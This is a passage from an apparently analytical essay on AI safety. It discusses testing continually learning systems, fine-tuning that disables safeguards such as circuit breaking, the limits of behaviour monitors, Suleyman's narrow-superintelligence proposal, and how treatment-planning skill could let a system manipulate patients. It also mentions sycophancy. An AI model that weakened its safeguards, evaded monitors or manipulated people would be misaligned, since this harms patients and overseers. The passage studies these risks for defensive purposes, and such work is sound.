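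Testing every possible later version isn't practical either. A system that could learn any combination of 20 fields would have over a million (2²⁰) possible sets of competences, even ignoring the order in which it learned them.

Testers could instead try to teach the system something dangerous and record how much data, time and money that takes. O'Brien and colleagues in effect did this when they fine-tuned their filtered models. A realistic test would also have to include documents, search tools and whatever memory the system keeps, because none of the safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. The result would only be an upper limit on the difficulty, since someone else might find a better way to teach the system.

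A safeguard that works at release may fail after ordinary fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, although the same text didn't restore knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data. A hospital could similarly weaken a safeguard unintentionally by training its system on patient letters.

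Some warning signs take little work to monitor. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect a problem from the toxic persona feature before their test questions revealed it. With the formula from Mukherjee and colleagues, a hospital could check only radiology and estimate how far bad advice had spread. But on models they hadn't used to fit it, the formula typically explained only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers, compared with 94% of the variation in sycophancy. Both methods detect bad behaviour, so a well-behaved system could acquire a dangerous skill without triggering either.

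A more cautious developer could collect what the system learns at work, train a new version centrally and test it before release, as Drexler's services would. Testers would then examine each version with its weights fixed. The hospital would have to wait for improvements, and the system could still learn from its notes and documents between releases.

### Superintelligence for one field

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, argues for systems that concentrate on particular problems and have limited autonomy. He doubts that anyone knows how to control a system that keeps improving itself across every subject, because people would have to align and contain it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He expects separate superintelligences for different fields to be easier to control.

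Medicine is his main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases, whereas doctors diagnosed about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that coordinates language models, and those models are competent in much more than medicine. Microsoft has limited the task it gives them without limiting their competence.

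Suleyman's other examples are harder to limit to one field. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, gets things done and pushes back when that is in their interests. Such a companion would need to understand people and much of what they care about. He expects medical superintelligence to plan and predict in working hospitals, as well as diagnose.

The success of a year of treatment depends on whether the patient takes her pills, can get to appointments and is hiding how much she drinks. A system that planned treatment well would have to predict these things, and might have to persuade her to change her habits. Similar abilities would help it manipulate people. The theorem from Richens and colleagues gives some support to the objection that such competence doesn't stay narrow, because it implies that an agent able to pursue many goals that take many steps must contain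 a model of its world.

A model of patients needn't include computer security or the stock market, however, and a system can know a great deal without being free to act on it. A hospital could let its system propose treatments but require a doctor to approve them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could also leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users can open. This safeguard relies on controlling access to the material, not on the model being unable to learn it.

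A narrow field does not guarantee safety either. Protein models contain no knowledge of politics or persuasion, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could misuse them to design dangerous pathogens. Suleyman also recognises that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and thinks preventing this will require companies and governments to coordinate.

The proposal is most convincing for jobs with a clear technical result. A system can probably design a better battery or read a scan without knowing much about people, and its developers can check the work without giving it any power to act. A hospital that wanted the same system to run a ward would have to give it much of the knowledge and freedom that Suleyman hopes to withhold.
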